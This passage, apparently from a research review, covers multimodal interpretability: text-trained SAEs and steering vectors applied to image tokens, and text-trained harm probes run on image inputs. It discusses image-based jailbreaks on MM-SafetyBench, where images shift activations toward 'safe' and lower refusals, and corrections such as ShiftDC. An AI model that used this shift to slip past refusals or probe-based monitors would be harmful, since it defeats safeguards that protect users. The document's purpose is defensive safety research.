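Kravets and colleagues conclude that LLaMA's internal space is harder for a projector to map into without guidance. That may be right, but the comparison also changes the SAEs, since LLaMA's come from a different project, LLaMA Scope, and have a different design. The ordinary LLaMA projector may also have trained poorly. With DINOv2, it scored 41.0 on GQA, while the much smaller Gemma-2-2B scored 43.5 with the same encoder and training data.

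A bad fit also doesn't show that the image tokens lack language-related content. A text SAE could fail on LLaMA because the content is present in a form the SAE doesn't pick up, as happened with the logit lens on Krojer and colleagues' Llama-3-8B models.

### Training the projector to fit the SAE

Kravets and colleagues' method, VISTA, removes the mismatch by changing the image tokens. Ordinary projector training minimises the error in predicting the words of the answer, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$. VISTA adds the SAE's reconstruction error on the image tokens:

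$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell\in M}\lVert \mathrm{SAE}_\ell(h^{\ell})-h^{\ell}\rVert^2.$$

$M$ is a chosen set of layers, in most experiments the first five. The language model, the encoder and the SAEs stay frozen, so training can only adjust the projector. It lowers the new term by making the projector's outputs easier to rebuild from text features after they pass through the early layers.

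With the new loss term, image tokens were close to text tokens in both reconstruction error and share of active features from the first layer in all three language models. This is unsurprising, because it is mostly what the loss optimises for. The change in match rate is more informative, because the new term doesn't reward correct labels. A projector could satisfy it by mapping an image of a cat to a representation of grass that reconstructs perfectly. Yet the match rate for DINOv2 with Gemma-2-2B rose about threefold on average across layers, and LLaMA reached rates similar to Gemma's.

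Kravets and colleagues also tested 500 clipart images, sketches, paintings and infographics, which differ from the photographs that dominate the training data. The match rate was 0.58, compared with 0.63 for familiar kinds of image. Image tokens activated 0.42% of the dictionary and text tokens 0.48%, or roughly 70 and 80 features in a dictionary of 16,000.

### Whether features fire in the right place

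A "cat" feature can count as a match even if it fires on the sofa, so Kravets and colleagues measured localisation on 380 photographs from COCO, a dataset in which people have drawn a box around each object. They took the three strongest features at each layer and kept only those whose labels matched an object in the picture. They then checked whether the image token on which each feature was most active lay inside that object's box.

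| Encoder | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.201 | 0.642 | 0.261 |
| I-JEPA | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.770 |
| DINOv2 | 0.927 | 0.918 | 0.913 |

These scores should be compared with chance, which depends on the size of the boxes. If an object's box fills a fifth of the image, a randomly chosen patch will land in it 20% of the time, so CLIP's 0.201 may be no better than chance. DINOv2's scores are too high for chance to explain much of them, unless the boxes were very large.

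Kravets and colleagues attribute the difference to the encoders' training. CLIP was trained to match whole pictures to whole captions, which did little to keep each patch's content separate, whereas DINOv2's training rewarded local detail. But CLIP's score triples when Gemma-2-9B replaces Gemma-2-2B, so the encoder can't be the only cause. Neo and colleagues' patch-removal experiments on LLaVA-1.5, which also uses CLIP, likewise suggest that CLIP's tokens keep a good deal of local information.

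One possible explanation is that a few tokens with unusually large norms have the strongest activations regardless of the feature. With CLIP and Gemma-2-2B, only about five different tokens per picture supplied the strongest activations across the layers, compared with about nine for DINOv2. Comparing activations after dividing each token by its norm would test this. Meanwhile, anyone who uses a text SAE to highlight part of a picture in a CLIP-based model should first check the highlights against labelled boxes.

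### Removing a cat, adding a dog

If image tokens use the text SAE's directions, editing the tokens along those directions should change the model's description of the image. Kravets and colleagues tested this on 100 COCO photographs in which the chosen object filled between 2% and 30% of the picture. They either subtracted the SAE direction for that object or added the direction for a different one, with a strength of 10, at the patches inside the object's box in the first two or three layers of the language model. In one case, the model described a picture of a cat on a couch with a pillow as a dog on a couch with a pillow.

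A language model scored each description from 0 to 2. It gave 0 if the edit failed, 1 if the edit worked but the description also contained invented details, and 2 if the edit worked and the rest stayed faithful to the picture. For replacement, the edit failed if the description still mentioned the old object. The averages for Gemma-2-2B, and for two methods that use SAEs trained on the CLIP encoder itself, were:

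| Method | Removal | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| VISTA with DINOv2 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| DINOv2 without the added loss | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| VISTA with I-JEPA | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| VISTA with CLIP | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| VisionSAE (CLIP) | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| PatchSAE (CLIP) | 0.65 | 0.99 |

The headline gains, 35% on removal and 47% on replacement, come from comparing VISTA using DINOv2 with the best CLIP method for each task. When all the methods use CLIP, VISTA loses both comparisons by a wide margin. The results therefore support combining VISTA with DINOv2, but don't show that text SAEs are generally better than image SAEs for editing.

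Replacing an object is a more convincing test than removing it. A damaging push at the right patches could make the model stop mentioning a cat, and there was no matched random control to rule this out. About half of the removals (49 of 100) also added invented details, such as a person on the couch where the cat had been. A random push is very unlikely to produce the new object the experimenter chose, yet VISTA with DINOv2 replaced the object in 87 of 100 pictures, 59 of them without inventing anything else. LLaMA-3.1-8B did slightly better, replacing it in 93.

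The failure without the added loss is harder to interpret. Kravets and colleagues used the same steering strength of 10 in both cases, but the added loss is a squared error, which a projector can partly reduce by shrinking the norms of the image tokens. Steering at the same strength would then change the direction of VISTA's tokens more than that of ordinary ones. Some of the improvement could therefore come from effectively stronger steering, and comparing the tokens' norms with and without the loss would help to settle this.

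Rajaram and colleagues tested text-derived directions in the ordinary LLaVA-NeXT. They built vectors meant to turn one kind of object into another, using either the output vectors of the two class names or the activations those names produce as text. Neither kind worked better than a random vector when added at the image tokens, while vectors built from pictures of the two classes worked well. The researchers tried several strengths, so a poor choice of strength is a less likely explanation for the failure here. Their directions did not come from an SAE, but the result agrees with the near-total failure of VISTA's comparison model.

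VISTA's edits also extend to less concrete ideas. Adding a "danger" direction at the patches showing a dog changed the model's answer from yes to no on whether the dog was safe to approach. This single example shows that the model responds to the direction at those patches. It doesn't show that the feature activates on its own when a picture contains something dangerous, which a monitor for the cleaning-fluid case would need.

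### What the added loss costs

VISTA's effect on general performance depended on the language model. The table gives scores without and then with the added loss on GQA and on POPE, which tests whether a model claims to see objects that aren't there.

| Model | GQA | POPE (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, CLIP | 43.0 → 41.0 | 80.2 → 75.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, DINOv2 | 43.5 → 42.1 | 72.5 → 74.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, CLIP | 49.6 → 44.2 | 82.5 → 77.0 |
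| Gemma-2-9B, DINOv2 | 47.4 → 47.3 | 83.0 → 82.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, CLIP | 41.3 → 44.5 | 76.5 → 79.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, DINOv2 | 41.0 → 51.6 | 78.5 → 83.3 |

The losses were small for Gemma with DINOv2 and larger with CLIP. Perception scores on another benchmark, MME, fell for every Gemma combination, including a 21% drop for Gemma-2-2B with I-JEPA. LLaMA improved on nearly every measure. Kravets and colleagues suggest that the SAE term acts as a useful regulariser for LLaMA, but a gain of more than ten points on GQA could also mean that the ordinary LLaMA projector was a poor baseline.

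Applying the loss to more layers raised the match rate only up to a point. When the loss was applied to all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, the match rate in the last layers was lower than with the best setting. The version that applied the loss to five layers stayed closest to the ordinary model's benchmark scores.

The larger drawback is that VISTA changes the model to suit the tool, which limits what one can conclude. Its results show that a projector can express pictures in text features and still support a working model. They don't show that ordinary models do this, and the versions trained without the loss are direct evidence that some don't. A company building a model could train it this way from the start, but an auditor who receives a finished model would have to retrain its projector, and would then be reading a different model from the one people use.

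### Reuse, adapt or train

For a finished model, the easiest option is to reuse a text SAE unchanged, since it needs no training and already has labels. The evidence that this works consists of Claude's four features and Gemma's late layers, and LLaMA-3.1-8B is a clear counterexample. It therefore makes sense to first run the three measures on the model and layer in question, dividing the error by the variance. If the SAE fits image tokens nearly as well as text, its labels can suggest what an image token contains, though someone still has to check them against the images. If it doesn't, the absence of a "poison" feature isn't evidence that the model has missed the danger.

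Adapting the SAE takes more work, but possibly not much more. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues continued training published text SAEs on activations from 50,000 image-question pairs. They did this for LLaVA-MORE, PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5-2B, whose language models descend from LLaMA-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-1.7B. They compared training on the image tokens, on the text tokens that follow the image, and on both.

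Training on the text tokens gave the lowest share of unexplained variance and kept the features closest to their original directions. Including image tokens rotated the early-layer features much further. This suggests avoiding the poor fit at image positions by reading the picture's influence at the words of the question, where activations still resemble those from text. The adapted SAE was trained on activations from prompts with pictures, so it is no longer a text-derived tool, but it keeps much of the original dictionary.

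Batra and colleagues then looked for features that had rotated a lot during adaptation, responded to visual inputs and activated more on a particular task. They tested each feature by removing its direction at the text tokens in every layer. Removing the features with the largest effects on spatial relations, such as "above" and "left of", lowered accuracy on yes-or-no questions about those relations by an average of 10 to 15 points in the three models, while general question answering changed by at most 1.5 points. In PaliGemma 2, removing randomly chosen features from the same layers lowered spatial accuracy by 0.5 points. The averages make the method look more effective than it is, because they cover the features with the largest drops and because the researchers tested each feature on questions drawn from the examples that activated it most.

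They also applied this to harmful requests whose intent is only clear from the picture and the text together. In PaliGemma 2, removing the top feature for each of six kinds of harm reduced the share of successful attacks by 18 to 28 percentage points. The average reduction over all 1,061 candidate features was 9.7 points, and removing a minority of them made the model's output collapse, which is worse than a refusal.

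The features that Batra and colleagues consider most useful are those whose directions changed most during adaptation, so their original text labels are the least likely to remain accurate. Batra and colleagues wrote new labels with GPT-4o-mini. They also found that firing on the right inputs wasn't enough to identify a useful feature. When they selected PaliGemma 2 features by firing alone, removing those features lowered scores by 15 points on spatial questions but by 26 points on general ones.

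Training a new SAE on image and text tokens together takes the most compute of the options. Rajaram and colleagues did this at five layers of LLaVA-NeXT 7B, using 1.5 billion tokens from captioned images and 32,000 features per layer. Replacing the image tokens with their reconstructions only slightly lowered the model's benchmark scores, so the SAEs kept most of the image information the model used. Replacing all the tokens brought accuracy close to chance. Rajaram and colleagues attribute this drop to the training data, which was mostly captions, while the benchmarks used complicated multiple-choice questions. An SAE trained on both kinds of token can therefore represent images well but the surrounding text poorly.

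In a model whose language layers had been trained on images, human raters found that a larger share of the features in later layers responded to the same concept in text and in images. This fits the late convergence in Gemma. But the raters found the SAE features only slightly easier to interpret than the model's individual neurons, so the extra training improved interpretability less than one might expect.

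Training on both text and images doesn't make image features as clean as text features. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, trained SAEs on both kinds of token in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and scored how consistently each feature responded to one concept. At layer 15, a standard SAE scored 0.869 on text but only 0.492 on images. One feature for a park bench, for instance, also fired on the grass. Liao and colleagues then grouped neighbouring patches that attend to one another, and added penalties that encourage each feature to activate across one group and not the others. At the same layer, this raised the overlap between features and the matching image regions from 0.516 to 0.594, where 1 is perfect overlap.

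Kravets and colleagues argue against new SAEs because they take too much computation to train and label. Gemma Scope took about a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and labelling the features for Gemma-2-2B alone would take around half a million requests to a language model. But those figures cover whole collections of SAEs. Inspecting one layer requires only one SAE, and an SAE with 16,000 features needs about 16,000 labels. VISTA takes 200 to 290 hours on A100 processors, including the projector training that any model of this design requires.

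Whether to adapt a text SAE or train a new one depends mainly on how much data is available. To compare the two approaches on LLaVA-MORE, Batra and colleagues also trained an SAE from random initialization on the same 50,000 pairs. Its ten top-ranked spatial features fired on every test example, and removing them had no effect on spatial accuracy. But 50,000 images supply only about 29 million image tokens in that model, far fewer than the 1.5 billion tokens Rajaram and colleagues used. Adapting is the better choice when the dataset is small and a text SAE has been published for the same language model. For a model like Chameleon, which has no text-only predecessor, training a new SAE on text and images together is simpler.

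## Steering visual answers with vectors taken from text

VISTA could steer the model from "cat" to "dog" only after its developers had retrained the projector, and the text vectors that Rajaram and colleagues added to the ordinary LLaVA-NeXT did no better than random ones. Gan and colleagues had more success with finished models, without changing any weights. They took vectors from a text-only language model and added them to the activations of the multimodal model built from it. They used PaliGemma2-3B and PaliGemma2-10B, built from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and Idefics3-8B, built from Llama-3.1-8B.

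In an earlier paper, *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) studied task vectors, which are activations that encode the task a prompt calls for. They found that a task vector derived from text could trigger the correct output for an image, and that a vector from a base language model also worked in the vision-language model fine-tuned from it. Task vectors only select what the model does with a picture, whereas Gan and colleagues wanted to change what the model reports seeing, and then to make its answers more accurate.

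### The colour test

Gan and colleagues showed PaliGemma2-10B a yellow-orange image. They took the direction of a "red" feature from the Gemma Scope sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B, scaled it to length one, and added it to the image tokens at layer 20. At a strength of about 25, the model's answer was still yellow-orange. The probability of "orange" peaked at about 50, and "red" became dominant beyond 75. Other colours behaved similarly. Steering a green image towards blue produced teal at intermediate strengths, and steering a red image towards blue produced purple.

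The answer changes from yellow to orange to red, which suggests that the vector combines with the colour already in the image. If it only made the word "red" more likely, one would expect the answer to jump straight from yellow to red. This isn't conclusive, because "orange" is related to both "yellow" and "red" in the model's vocabulary, so making "red" more likely could also make "orange" more likely. Adding the same vector at the question's words would help to separate the two explanations.

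Gan and colleagues steered only the image tokens, so the change could reach the answer only if later layers still used those tokens. The test therefore shows that a text-derived direction can affect this model's answers when applied at image positions, but it covers only a handful of colour examples and has no matched random control.

### From twenty sentences to a vector

For the accuracy tests, Gan and colleagues used four concepts: spatial relationships, counting, attributes and entities. They collected 20 short sentences for each concept and marked one anchor word per sentence, such as "on" in "The cat is on the table" or "three" in "There are three apples in the basket". They ran the sentences through the text-only model and used three methods to extract a vector at each layer.

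The simplest method is a difference of means, which they call mean shift. They averaged the activations at the anchor words, subtracted the average at other words from the same sentences, and did not rescale the resulting vector. For the SAE version, they found the features most active on the anchor words, had OpenAI's o3-mini discard those whose labels and example texts didn't fit the concept, and averaged the directions of the rest. Fewer than ten features per concept remained at any layer. The last method was a linear probe that separates anchor words from other words. Because they had only twenty anchors and the activations have thousands of entries, they compressed the activations to 10 dimensions before training the probe, then mapped its weights back to full size.

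These vectors work differently from the "red" one. The spatial vector points towards relation words in general and doesn't favour "left" over "right", so it can't simply push the model to the correct option. Any gain must come from a change in how the model handles the question or the picture.

A left-right vector might not have worked anyway. Zeng and colleagues tested one in UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, three models that generate both text and images. It failed in most settings, and even when taken from text and applied to text, it had only minor effects in two of the models. For each of the other seven concepts they tested, including emotion, size and colour, text-derived vectors recovered more than 80% of the effect of image-derived vectors on image generation, at some range of layers in every model.

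### Choosing the layer, strength and positions

Steering with a vector also requires choosing a layer, a strength and a set of token positions. To narrow down the layers, Gan and colleagues cut off attention to the image tokens after each layer in turn and measured how much accuracy fell. They then searched layers 5 to 20 in the two smaller models and 15 to 30 in PaliGemma2-10B, trying six strengths at each layer, for a total of 96 combinations of layer and strength per vector. They steered the text tokens, the image tokens or both, but never the answer tokens.

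The steering strengths again depended on the length of the activations. For vectors of length one, the search covered strengths from 10 to 60 in PaliGemma2 but only 0.2 to 1.2 in Idefics3, whose activations are much shorter. The mean-shift vectors kept their original length, so the search for them covered 0.1 to 1.0 in every model.

The questions came from CV-Bench, a benchmark of visual reasoning. Gan and colleagues split each category into 500 to 600 questions for the search and 150 for the final test. For each vector, they used only the search questions to find the layer and strength with the highest accuracy. The reported accuracies are consistent with a test set of 150. For example, 76.0% is 114 correct answers and 83.3% is 125.

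For each concept, GPT-4o wrote 30 instructions of 5 to 50 words, and the baseline was the one that did best on the search questions. One instruction was to emphasise objects' positions relative to each other.

### Eleven more correct answers

Counts are clearer than percentages for test sets this small. Without steering, out of 150 questions of each type, PaliGemma2-3B answered 114 spatial and 89 counting questions correctly, PaliGemma2-10B answered 119 and 95, and Idefics3 answered 110 and 89. The table shows the change in correct answers for the two best extraction methods.

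| Model | Steered tokens | Spatial, mean shift | Spatial, SAE | Counting, mean shift | Counting, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | Text | +11 | +9 | +1 | +1 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | Image | +4 | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | Both | +8 | +8 | +4 | +5 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | Text | +6 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | Image | −1 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | Both | +6 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
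| Idefics3-8B | Text | +10 | +4 | +1 | −1 |
| Idefics3-8B | Image | +5 | +7 | +2 | +1 |
| Idefics3-8B | Both | +11 | +6 | +2 | +4 |

Probe vectors were less reliable. On spatial questions, they raised the number of correct answers by at most eight, in Idefics3, and lowered it by three when applied at the text tokens of PaliGemma2-10B. The best of the 30 instructions changed the number of correct spatial answers by −3, −3 and +3 in the three models, and the number of correct counting answers by +2, −1 and 0.

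The headline gain of 7.3 percentage points is therefore 11 more correct answers. It came from steering only the text tokens in PaliGemma2-3B, although the paper's discussion attributes it to steering both text and image tokens. In the original abstract and that of the 2026 ACL version, Gan and colleagues also credit mean shift with a 3.3-point gain in counting. The results table instead lists that gain, which is five answers, under the SAE vector and shows a gain of four answers for mean shift.

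A net gain of 11 answers could be luck, depending on how many correct answers the steering spoiled. An exact McNemar test, which uses only the questions where the two runs differ, gives a p-value of about 0.001 if steering corrected 11 answers and spoiled none, but about 0.06 if it corrected 20 and spoiled 9. Picking the best of many cells also makes a lucky result more likely. Mean shift raised the spatial score in eight of nine settings, which is fairly good evidence of some effect, even though the settings share the same test questions and so aren't independent. The counting gains are too small to distinguish from chance.

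Results were weak for PaliGemma2-10B. Of its six tests at image tokens, including the probe's, four left accuracy unchanged, one reduced the number of correct answers by one, and one increased it by two. When Gan and colleagues steered the same model's image tokens to turn yellow into red, red became dominant only at strengths above 75. Their search for SAE and probe vectors stopped at 60, so the range may have been too low. For mean shift in PaliGemma2-3B on spatial questions, the search selected layer 5 and a strength of 1.0, the lowest layer and highest strength available, so there may be better settings outside the grid.

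It is also unclear how much of the gain depends on the concept. In PaliGemma2-3B, the attribute vector, built from words such as "red" and "beautiful", also improved spatial accuracy, as did the entity vector, though by less. Gan and colleagues suggest that these vectors help the model identify the objects in the question. That may be so, but almost any vector that points from filler words towards more meaningful words might help, and the 2025 version of the paper has no matched random control to test this.

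### Results on other test sets

Gan and colleagues then applied the vectors to five other datasets, keeping the layers and strengths from CV-Bench. What'sUp-A and What'sUp-B ask how two household objects are arranged, BLINK asks which of two boxes fits an object better, and CLEVR and Super-CLEVR ask for counts of objects in computer-generated scenes. The researchers did choose again between text tokens, image tokens and both, using 50 examples from each of the larger sets and 25 from BLINK and Super-CLEVR. These are the accuracies before and after mean-shift steering:

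| Test set | PaliGemma2-3B | PaliGemma2-10B | Idefics3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What'sUp-A | 62.7 → 75.4 | 68.5 → 74.9 | 62.2 → 61.9 |
| What'sUp-B | 60.6 → 60.3 | 81.8 → 82.1 | 52.0 → 63.4 |
| BLINK | 41.2 → 44.3 | 51.6 → 57.7 | 53.6 → 55.7 |
| CLEVR | 52.4 → 67.1 | 70.7 → 80.4 | 59.8 → 94.0 |
| Super-CLEVR | 26.9 → 33.1 | 40.0 → 44.6 | 66.5 → 68.5 |

Across all 15 combinations, mean shift gained 7.6 points on average, SAE vectors 6.0, probes 3.9 and the best instruction 1.0. Some of these gains are much too large to be due to chance. Gan and colleagues report significance tests for What'sUp-A and CLEVR, the sets with the largest improvements, and mean shift was significant in five of six cases. The 95% interval for PaliGemma2-3B on What'sUp-A runs from 8.9 to 17.0 points. (The significance table gives a gain of 12.0 points for PaliGemma2-10B on CLEVR, while the main table gives 9.8.) The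 best gain on BLINK, by contrast, is six answers out of 97.

The average falls from 7.6 to about 5.7 without Idefics3's 34-point jump on CLEVR. In a post about the work, Gan and colleagues suggest that the models had a latent ability to count that they weren't using on images. But the unsteered Idefics3 did better on Super-CLEVR, which is harder, than on CLEVR, so I suspect a problem with the format of its answers. The questions ask for only a number, and a vector built from number words could make the model more likely to reply with one. Sorting the baseline's errors into wrong counts and badly formatted replies would show whether this is the cause.

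The variation in the spatial results is hard to explain. The same vector that raised PaliGemma2-3B's score by almost 13 points on What'sUp-A had no effect on What'sUp-B, and Idefics3 showed the opposite pattern. Anyone using such a vector on a new kind of question would have to test it there first.

### Why steering the words often works as well

In all three models, mean shift gained more spatial answers when applied to text tokens than to image tokens. Steering both gained at most one more answer than steering text tokens alone. For counting, steering image tokens tended to gain slightly more than steering text tokens, by at most three answers.

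One explanation is that the vector helps the model extract the right information from the image. Zhang and colleagues found that image information flows into the question tokens before it reaches the last position. A vector added to the question tokens can change what they attend to in the image, even if the image tokens contain nothing resembling the vector.

Idefics3 gives the clearest evidence for this. Like LLaVA, it has a causal mask, so steering the question's words can't change the image tokens before them, yet it answered ten more spatial questions correctly. PaliGemma2 has no such mask over the prompt, so a vector added to the words at layer 5 can alter the image tokens from the next layer onward. This makes it harder to separate the effects of steering text positions from those of steering image positions.

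The text-token result in Idefics3 mostly shows that a steering vector transfers between two versions of a language model, since the vector came from text and was applied to text tokens. This is useful for improving answers, but it is little evidence that a text-derived probe could read the same concept from an image token.

Text-derived vectors can have a strong effect when added at image tokens. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) built vectors for six emotions from short stories. They added these vectors at the image tokens while Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Ministral-3-8B processed photographs of faces. The text vectors shifted the reported emotion about as much as vectors built from faces, although the cosine similarity between the two kinds was only 0.15 to 0.31. In Qwen3-VL,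 random vectors of equal size had almost no effect.

Xing and colleagues made each vector half as long as the average activation at the layer, so its size suited the activations it changed. They also took the vectors from the multimodal model itself, which rules out the change in weights as a cause of failure. But their test resembles the colour test more than the spatial one, because the concept in an "anger" vector is also the answer it produces. Shifting a model's answer towards anger is easier than making it better at recognising anger, and the same goes for pushing a model towards refusal. For image tokens, there is good evidence that steering can push an answer in a chosen direction, but only weak evidence that it can improve accuracy.

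### When a vector survives multimodal training

Gan and colleagues' vectors had to survive the training that turned Gemma and Llama into multimodal models. Suppose this training moves the activation for an input $x$ by $\delta(x)$. A difference of means $r$ then becomes

$$r' = r + \bar\delta_+ - \bar\delta_-,$$

where $\bar\delta_+$ and $\bar\delta_-$ are the average movements of the two groups of inputs. If both groups move by the same average amount, the vector stays exactly as it was, however far the activations have moved. It changes only to the extent that training treats the groups differently.

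Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, measured how concepts change during fine-tuning in LLaVA with a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna. They fine-tuned the model to emphasise places, colours or sentiments in its captions. For a word such as "bus", they grouped the associated activations into 20 clusters, treated each cluster's centre as a concept, and labelled it with its highest-scoring vocabulary entries. They compared the labels before and after fine-tuning and found that some concepts had only become more specialised, while others had changed completely. The overlap between old and new labels fell as training continued.

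They then tried to predict the new concepts from the old ones by averaging the movement of each old concept's examples and adding this average to the concept's centre. Most of the shifted concepts matched the fine-tuned ones better than the originals did, though the recovery was partial. Recovery was better for concepts whose examples had moved in a similar direction. After colour fine-tuning, the correlation between the consistency of the movement and the recovery was 0.65.

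This suggests that a text-derived vector is most likely to still work, perhaps after a simple correction, when training shifts the relevant activations in the same way. The evidence is indirect because Khayatan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA, which was already multimodal, and turning a text-only model into a multimodal one may shift its activations further. Their measure is also stricter than steering requires, because a shift shared by all inputs moves every concept's centre but cancels out when a steering vector is computed as a difference of means.

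*Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-8B. Its vector is the average activation on the words of a correct answer when written-out reasoning precedes them, minus the average on the same words without the reasoning. For each model, the researchers extracted the vector from text problems twice, once in the base language model and once in the multimodal model. At matching layers, the average cosine similarity between the two versions was 0.866 for InternVL2.5 but 0.531 for Qwen2.5-VL. Multimodal training can therefore leave a direction nearly intact in one model and change it considerably in another.

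The base model's vectors still worked in both multimodal models. Adding them to only the language tokens raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 66.6% to 68.3% in Qwen2.5-VL and from 67.8% to 69.0% in InternVL2.5. The multimodal models' own vectors raised it to 67.5% and 68.3%. On MathVision, which poses maths problems with pictures, the base vectors raised accuracy by 1.6 points in Qwen2.5-VL and 2.3 points in InternVL2.5. These gains are small, and the researchers picked the layer separately for each benchmark. Still, in Qwen2.5-VL the base vector was slightly more useful than the multimodal model's own version, which multimodal training had rotated by almost 60 degrees.

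Gan and colleagues leave for future work a comparison with vectors extracted from the multimodal model. This would be easy to run for their concepts, since the same 20 sentences can go through both versions of the model without any images. If the two vectors are similar and steering image tokens still fails, the change in weights is a less likely cause, and the next things to check are the strength of the vector and the image tokens.

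## Running text-trained harm probes on image inputs

A steering vector works if it pushes the model in the right direction, but a harm probe must also put each input on the correct side of a threshold. A probe can misclassify images for several reasons, and only some of them are easy to fix.

Suppose a probe fitted on text gives harmless requests an average score of −2 and harmful ones an average of +2. Each group follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the probe flags everything above 0, so it misclassifies about 2.3% of text requests. Now the same requests arrive with images, which change the scores in one of three ways:

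| Effect of the images | Average scores (harmless, harmful) | Error at the old threshold | Error at the best threshold | AUROC | Harmful inputs caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2, +2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.998 | 99% |
| Offset of −3 | −5, −1 | 42% | 2.3% | 0.998 | 99% |
| Gap halved (shrinkage) | −1, +1 | 16% | 16% | 0.92 | 64% |
| Gap turned to cosine 0.35 (rotation) | −0.7, +0.7 | 24% | 24% | 0.84 | 40% |

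The errors are calculated as if there were equal numbers of harmless and harmful inputs. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the order of the scores, so moving the threshold doesn't change it.

With the offset, 84% of harmful images read as safe, but the ranking is intact. Moving the threshold to −3 repairs the probe completely. So does re-centring, which for a single linear probe is the same operation. (Re-centring can do more in steering methods such as MARS, which act on the activation itself.)

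Re-centring can also go wrong if the image and text sets contain different proportions of harmful examples. Suppose the images are all harmless and have an average score of −5, while the text is half harmful and averages 0. Shifting the image average to 0 makes the probe flag half of all harmless images. The image average should instead be shifted to −2, the average for the harmless text.

Changing the threshold can't fix shrinkage or rotation. Shrinkage causes errors because the gap narrows while the spread stays the same. If the spread narrowed in proportion, the ranking would be unaffected. Under rotation, the gap is still 4 long, but only 4 × 0.35 = 1.4 of it lies along the probe. A new probe trained on images could recover the full gap and, if the spread is the same in every direction, the original 2.3% error. Retraining wouldn't help with shrinkage, so comparing a text-trained probe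 with an image-trained one helps to distinguish the two problems.

### Ninety per cent on text, sixty on images

In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. They took 160 harmful instructions from MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark of unsafe requests with images, and 160 harmless ones from LLaVA's training data, each with three image versions. For the text version, they replaced the image with a caption written by the model being tested. They then trained a linear probe on each layer's activation at the last prompt token, using 128 instructions of each kind, and tested it on the other 32 of each.

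In the middle layers, probes trained and tested on text reached about 90% accuracy. Probes trained and tested on image inputs reached only about 65%, and probes trained on text and tested on image inputs about 60%. The text-trained probes labelled about 95% of harmless image inputs and about 70% of harmful ones as safe.

The errors are mostly harmful inputs labelled "safe", as an offset would produce, but an offset can't explain all of them. If the scores followed normal curves like those in the table, 90% accuracy on text would mean that the two averages were about 2.6 standard deviations apart. The percentages for image inputs imply a gap of only about 1.1, so even the best threshold would raise accuracy to only about 71%. A probe trained directly on image inputs did no better, at 65%, which points to shrinkage more than rotation. These estimates are rough, because the test set was small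 and the real scores may not follow normal curves. Zou and colleagues don't report AUROC for these probes, which would show how well they still rank harmful inputs above safe ones.

The test data also complicate the comparison. The harmful and harmless inputs come from different datasets, so a probe could partly learn to tell the datasets apart. The model also wrote each caption after seeing the request, so the caption may name a danger that the model has to infer from the image. This could explain some of the drop from 90%.

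### Splitting the shift

Zou and colleagues next measured how much of the modality shift points towards "safe". They defined a safety direction $s$ as the average activation on harmless text minus the average on harmful text, and compared it with the average change in activations from the text version of a harmful request to its image version. The cosine similarity was above 0.7 for requests that the model answered and below 0.2 for requests that it refused. A similarity of 0.7 means that about half of the shift's squared length lies along $s$. Blank images also moved activations towards "safe", so the content of the picture can't be the whole cause.

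Zou and colleagues describe this as a clear correlation between the shift and the success of attacks, but the correlation is based on four groups of inputs. They formed two of those groups by sorting requests according to whether the model had refused, so the sorting itself set those groups' success rates at 0% and 100%. The result shows that these two groups differ along $s$, but it is weak evidence for how strongly a given shift affects refusal.

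Their correction, ShiftDC, removes the part of the shift that lies along $s$ and keeps the rest, which should hold the visual detail. For each input, the model writes a caption, and a further pass gives the activation $h_{\text{cap}}$ for the request with the caption in place of the image. With $m = h_{\text{img}} - h_{\text{cap}}$, the corrected activation is

$$\hat h_{\text{img}} = h_{\text{img}} - \frac{m\cdot s}{\lVert s\rVert^2}\,s.$$

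Taking the product of both sides with $s$ gives $s\cdot\hat h_{\text{img}} = s\cdot h_{\text{cap}}$, so ShiftDC replaces the image input's position along the safety direction with the caption's. This is more powerful than re-centring because it sets the score separately for each input, which would repair all three faults in the table. But the repair depends on the caption. If the caption for the photograph of the cleaning fluids mentions two bottles but omits what their labels say, the corrected score won't reflect the danger. Someone who only wants a monitor could run the text probe directly on the request and caption.

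### How much the caption contributes

Zou and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a typical refusal phrase, and as a successful attack otherwise. MM-SafetyBench has 13 scenarios, but several ask for legal, financial or health advice, which LLaVA-1.5-7B almost always gives with or without the correction. The averages for the eight clearly harmful scenarios are therefore more informative. The table combines the benchmark's three image formats and also includes MM-Vet, a test of general ability with images.

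| LLaVA-1.5-7B | No correction | Caption replaces image | ShiftDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks succeeding, eight clearly harmful scenarios | 41% | 14% | 9% |
| Attacks succeeding, all 13 scenarios | 62% | 44% | 40% |
| MM-Vet score | 30.5 | 25.4 | 30.4 |

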